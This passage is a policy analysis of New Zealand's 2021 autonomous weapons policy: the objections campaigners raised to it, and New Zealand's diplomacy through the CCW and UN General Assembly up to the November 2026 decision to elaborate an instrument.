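Twyford said the policy was consistent with "maintaining interoperability with key defence partners" and left technology companies free to pursue peaceful AI. The minute mentions neither interoperability nor the technology sector, but the way ministers framed the policy protects both. The proposed ban depends on how a weapon performs, so it does not rule out in advance any system that Australia or the United States is developing. Ministers did not agree to stop New Zealand's forces from working with partners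 who use weapons that New Zealand wants to ban. All the commitments concerned international efforts, so the NZDF could carry on as before until a treaty bound it.

This flexibility risks a disagreement with Australia, New Zealand's only formal military ally, which was developing an autonomous aircraft called the Ghost Bat and three kinds of very large underwater vehicle. Troath argued that autonomous weapons left more room for misunderstanding than nuclear-powered submarines, which New Zealand bars from its waters. Nobody could yet say whether an armed Ghost Bat would fail New Zealand's test. She urged the two governments to clarify their positions before Australia released its defence review in March 2023. She was probably right that vagueness would only postpone a disagreement, which could then arise when Australia brought a particular weapon to a joint exercise.

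Ministers wanted to limit weapons, not the robotics or computer vision inside them, so a firm that makes image-recognition software for farms would notice no change. The minute also contains nothing on exports of components, so the policy by itself would not affect a firm whose software ended up in a foreign weapon. In 2024, officials argued that limits could even help the industry, because the public might turn against AI more generally if uncontrollable weapons had devastating effects.

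### The objections

The New Zealand campaign called the policy "a good basis to move forward" on the day it was announced, and listed three faults in the same statement.

It thought a ban on weapons that target people was "absolutely essential", because such weapons were the reason for the ethical objection. Twyford replied that the policy was a starting point. The minute partly supports him, since the inter-agency working group still had to settle the details and nothing ministers had agreed would stop New Zealand from supporting such a ban in negotiations. But the ICRC's recommendation was already six months old, and Twyford's announcement cited the ICRC on the risks of these weapons. The ICRC also knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines, so armed forces would have had little to give up. Leaving out such a ban is therefore hard to justify on military grounds,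 unless ministers expected their partners to want these weapons later.

The campaign also objected to the support for interim steps, fearing that states seeking military dominance would encourage guidelines and declarations to delay a treaty. Twyford replied that interim steps could build support for one. A declaration can build support by getting reluctant governments used to the idea of limits, but it can also cause delay by letting them claim that limits already exist. The ICRC was closer to Twyford's view, describing political declarations and technical standards as complementary to new law.

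The record in Geneva supports the campaign's position. States adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but negotiations had still not begun two years later. Ministers could have reduced the risk by setting a date after which New Zealand would look outside the CCW, but they did not.

The campaign's remaining objection was the lack of a domestic law. Edwina Hughes's petition had requested one, and PACDAC's appointed members also supported the idea. Human Rights Watch thought such a law would strengthen the emerging international norm and add momentum to the talks. Twyford wanted to put international action first. Golriz Ghahraman, a Green MP, said New Zealand should do both.

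There is a practical case for Twyford's order, because a domestic ban using the announcement's broad definition could have covered the navy's Phalanx guns. Parliament would then have needed to write an exemption, and MPs would have had to decide how to distinguish permitted weapons from banned ones, which diplomats had been trying and failing to do since 2014.

But Parliament could have started with a narrower law against weapons that select people. The NZDF says New Zealand has none, so its forces would have lost no equipment, and the law would also have addressed the campaign's first objection. Allies might still have disliked it. New Zealand's anti-nuclear stance in the 1980s led the United States to suspend it from a military alliance, and defence relations took decades to recover fully. That dispute arose because New Zealand would not admit American ships, whereas a law limited to New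 Zealand's own forces and companies would not have kept any ally out.

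## What New Zealand has done with the policy, December 2021 to December 2026

Two governments have pursued the 2021 policy, both mainly through diplomacy. New Zealand was at first one of many states asking for rules on autonomous weapons. By October 2026 it was one of seven that formally proposed negotiating a treaty. The next month, CCW members agreed to draw up "an instrument" over two years, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. At home, MPs did not fully back a domestic ban, and MFAT paused the expert group that advised it on autonomous weapons.

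### A slow start, 2021 to 2023

Cabinet had hoped that the CCW's review conference in December 2021 would give the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) a "forward-leaning mandate". The conference had little more to build on than a proposal for a new GGE mandate. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes this largely to Russia, which along with India, Cuba and a few others had opposed most of the GGE's draft report that year. The chair therefore had to issue the draft as his own summary. The group resumed its discussions in 2022, but negotiations did not begin.

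New Zealand's policy was only a few weeks old, so it could hardly have changed the result. An informal group of ten other states, most of them Latin American, wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons, weapons that target people, and weapons "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability", according to Human Rights Watch (2021). New Zealand's test for a ban roughly covered the third category but not the first two. In a joint paper, New Zealand and 22 other states asked the GGE to acknowledge "the centrality of the human element in the use of force" (Argentina, Austria, Belgium et al., 2022).

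In 2023, New Zealand co-sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution that called for a report by the Secretary-General on the problems these weapons raise. That year the CCW's members also gave the GGE a more definite task, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group could therefore write the contents of an agreement but not decide whether it would be binding.

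The General Assembly was attractive because a majority can pass a resolution there and every UN member has a seat. The CCW, by contrast, had 126 parties in 2024, concentrated in richer countries. MFAT's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* says New Zealand promoted the resolution "in recognition of the limits of the CCW". But a resolution can't oblige any state to give up a weapon, so New Zealand used the Assembly to put pressure on the Geneva talks rather than replace them.

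### The petition in Parliament

Parliament took more than a year to consider Edwina Hughes's petition for a domestic ban, which PACDAC's appointed members supported. MPs heard the campaigners on 7 April 2022. In June the petition moved to the Foreign Affairs, Defence and Trade Committee, which reported in November. The committee agreed that national legislation and guidelines should accompany the international work, but did not fully support the request for New Zealand to act on its own. This still went further than Cabinet's policy, which left out domestic law.

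The campaign's December 2022 statement on Scoop sharply criticised how MPs had handled its petition. It complained that a committee with little experience of disarmament had done most of the work, and that the foreign affairs committee, which had followed the subject since 2013, then declined a briefing on recent developments. It also said that the MPs' report at one point confused autonomous search-and-rescue systems with weapons, and ignored the policy's omission of weapons that target people. This is a disappointed petitioner's account, but the change of committee would help to explain a weak report.

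The campaign wanted New Zealand to tell like-minded states that negotiations should begin as soon as possible, and to take a leading role in them. New Zealand took almost four years to do something close to this. The campaign was still pressing for a domestic ban in April 2025.

### The rules New Zealand proposed in 2024

After the change of government in November 2023, the new coalition led by the National Party reconfirmed the policy in January 2024. New Zealand's diplomats announced this at the GGE's next session, in a statement published as MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Reconfirming the policy required relatively little of the government, though, because it placed no limits on New Zealand's own forces until a treaty existed.

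The New Zealand Government gave its fullest account of the rules it wanted in its May 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. It asked for a "comprehensive and specific prohibition" on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL and "fail to meet relevant ethical requirements", and for regulation of the rest. It rejected a blanket ban, which it thought would be neither constructive nor widely supported "at this time", because some autonomous weapons might offer legitimate military benefits.

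The wording had changed since 2021. Cabinet's ban covered weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal *or* ethical requirements, so failing either test was enough. The 2024 version replaced that *or* with *and*. Read literally, it would not ban a weapon that is lawful but unethical, such as a border sentry gun with sensors good enough to recognise surrender. The change was probably loose drafting, since officials presented the position as unchanged and gave ethics its own section. But at the GGE's second session that year, New Zealand described the ban it wanted purely in terms of IHL, according to the statement on MFAT's website.

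A ban tied only to IHL would add less to existing law, which already forbids armies to use weapons that cannot comply with IHL. But it would make states agree on which weapons fail to comply, instead of each reviewing its own in private, and it could cover development as well as use.

In the submission, officials doubted that machines can follow the law. Before an attack, a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage. Officials argued that this takes judgement about the whole operation, which is hard to break down into "codable instructions". They also worried that biased data behind a targeting system could lead to human rights violations, and that nobody might be legally accountable when such a system broke the law.

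They thought it "almost certain" that autonomous weapons would spread and eventually reach armed groups, and they expected some governments to use them in policing. New Zealand's proposed rules are weakest against this danger. The rules would still allow people to build a small drone that a careful army can use lawfully, and others could then copy or steal it.

### The working group and its pause

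Cabinet had left the details of the policy to a working group, which MFAT set up in 2022 with a first mandate of twelve months. Its members were officials from MFAT, the Ministry of Defence, the Defence Force (NZDF) and the police, and eight outside experts. Two of the experts, the computer scientists Alistair Knott and Michael Winikoff, had argued publicly for a ban in 2019. The group was to hold four one-day meetings a year, all online.

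In July 2024 the ministry told members by email that it was pausing the group "due to resourcing constraints". RNZ's *Killer robot advisory group shut down at 'critical time'* (2024) quotes one member, Tom Gregory of the University of Auckland, who doubted this because members received a "tiny" daily payment and met only online. The ministry conceded that these payments were the group's only financial cost. Officials also spent time chairing and supporting the meetings, however, and that may have been the real constraint.

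Todd McClay, the associate foreign minister, gave a different reason. He called the group "extremely helpful" but said the ministry had paused it because international progress was so slow. This is not a very good reason, because the group's job was to develop New Zealand's own position, and slow talks gave it more time to do so. Two months earlier, the government had told the Secretary-General that keeping outside experts and civil society involved in the international discussions was "critical".

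McClay and the ministry both said the pause did not mean the subject had become a lower priority. Gregory thought the government seemed to be abandoning its efforts to regulate these weapons. New Zealand's later diplomacy shows that he was too pessimistic about the treaty. He also said it was time to ask critical questions, including whether people wanted New Zealand's forces to serve alongside militaries equipped with autonomous weapons, and that point has held up better. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade says the group's meetings are still paused.

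Gregory knew of no other body that gave the government this kind of expert opinion. PACDAC continued, with McClay as chair and a new term for its members from January 2025. Officials can't pause it because it exists by statute. But it covers everything from nuclear weapons to landmines, while the working group, which included computer scientists and other academics, dealt only with autonomous weapons.

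### The American declaration, AUKUS and military AI

In early 2024 New Zealand endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led set of voluntary commitments. The government called it an interim measure on the way to binding rules, and told the GGE that voluntary initiatives were "not a substitute" for such rules.

Campaigners did not believe this. Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand wrote in their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025) that New Zealand had endorsed the declaration "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine". They offered no evidence of that motive, and New Zealand went on to sponsor further resolutions and propose treaty talks. They also suspected, more generally, that states developing these weapons promote "responsible" military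 AI to undermine a treaty. The United States did resist binding rules in 2026. Phil Twyford had hoped interim steps would persuade it to accept them, but the declaration has not done much to achieve that.

The campaigners also worried about military integration. They argued that countries without autonomous weapons in effect acquire them as their forces move from working alongside better-equipped partners to merging systems with them. They pointed to the Defence Capability Plan, which the government had released that week, and its ambition for a "force multiplier with enhanced lethality" alongside Australia and the United States. New Zealand had also shown interest in the second pillar of AUKUS, under which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States share advanced military technology. RNZ reported that autonomous weapons are one focus of that work.

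Officials saw no contradiction. MFAT's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a submission to the UN from the same year, says the NZDF intends to use AI to improve its operations and remain interoperable with its partners. MFAT asked for it to be read with the 2024 submission on autonomous weapons. The officials' position is coherent, because New Zealand never opposed all autonomous weapons, and in June 2025 the only one the NZDF said it used was the Phalanx gun.

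Nobody outside government can check the claim of consistency against a particular weapon, because New Zealand has not published a list of systems, or even types of system, that would fail its test. If it joined AUKUS projects on autonomy, it would have to decide whether each one passed, and the experts who might have helped no longer meet.

The policy doesn't cover the AI that some armies use to propose targets for a human to approve, because these systems fall outside Twyford's definition of an autonomous weapon. The campaigners cited Israel's use of such systems in Gaza and wanted a treaty to cover them. New Zealand favours developing norms for military AI but has called for binding law only on autonomous weapons. The distinction is easy to defend when an officer studies each proposed target for an hour, but much harder when the officer has a few seconds, because the approval may then involve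 very little judgment.

### From supporter to sponsor

New Zealand sponsored General Assembly draft resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 resolution set up informal consultations open to all states. In MFAT's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention*, New Zealand said these would add "momentum and inclusivity". It called itself a "main sponsor" of the 2025 text in MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 sponsors, so New Zealand was part of a fairly small group but did not lead it.

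In Geneva, the GGE's Dutch chair had been revising a "rolling text" of elements since 2024. At the September 2025 session, New Zealand and 41 other countries said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of that text. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists France, which had rejected any negotiation in 2018, and Germany. It does not list Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States, New Zealand's closest military partners.

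By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the GGE's work as a basis for negotiations. The group adopted a set of elements by consensus early on Saturday 5 September. Løvold's article on the seven-state proposal discussed below reports that American and Russian delegates had first deleted or weakened widely supported provisions. A few days after the adoption, New Zealand told a preparatory meeting that it was "high time to move from deliberation towards the negotiation" of a binding framework, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026). It did not specify which weapons the framework should ban. At the same meeting, Sri Lanka asked for a ban on weapons that target human beings directly.

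In October New Zealand joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in submitting a draft mandate. The seven proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for the CCW's annual meeting that year, and left the contents of the protocol to the negotiators. This account comes from *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* by Løvold (2026), who covers the talks for a newsletter published by Lex International and plainly wants a treaty.

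This was the closest New Zealand had come to the leading role that Cabinet wanted in 2021. The timetable was very ambitious, because states had needed almost three years to agree on elements with no legal force. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, soon proposed a slower timetable.

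| | Seven states' proposal | Schialer's proposal | Decision of 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| Time allowed | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Legal status | Binding | Binding | Undecided |

### The decision of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 and that a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. But the CCW works by consensus, so treaty supporters had to keep making concessions.

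By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of the proposal. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

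Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, was more hopeful. He told AFP that the process should establish which weapons states can forbid under IHL and which they can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). This is almost exactly New Zealand's two-tier approach. But it is his interpretation, and a state that disagrees can point out that the conference removed the words that would have supported it. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

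The result was a partial success for New Zealand. States now have a deadline and a more definite task than discussion, and in 2021 they had neither. But New Zealand had asked for a binding protocol, and it accepted a text that lets Russia or the United States veto one at the end of the two years. New Zealand could also have blocked the text, because the decision needed consensus, but that would probably have left the CCW without a new mandate.

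States can get around the veto. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any state can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 or more states that supported the GGE's elements may not provide that majority, because some are not parties to the CCW and others may not want to start talks over the objections of the United States. The other obvious place to negotiate is the General Assembly, where 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026.

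Campaigners can cite the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as precedents, because states negotiated them without the main military powers. But in October 2025 New Zealand told the General Assembly that it was "deeply concerned" about withdrawals from these treaties by Poland, Latvia, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia. The same countries could stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia refused to join, or later leave it.

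New Zealand has not said publicly whether talks without Russia and the United States would meet Cabinet's condition that any other forum be "credible". In September 2026, the American delegation called the CCW the "most credible forum" and noted that it included all the key countries.
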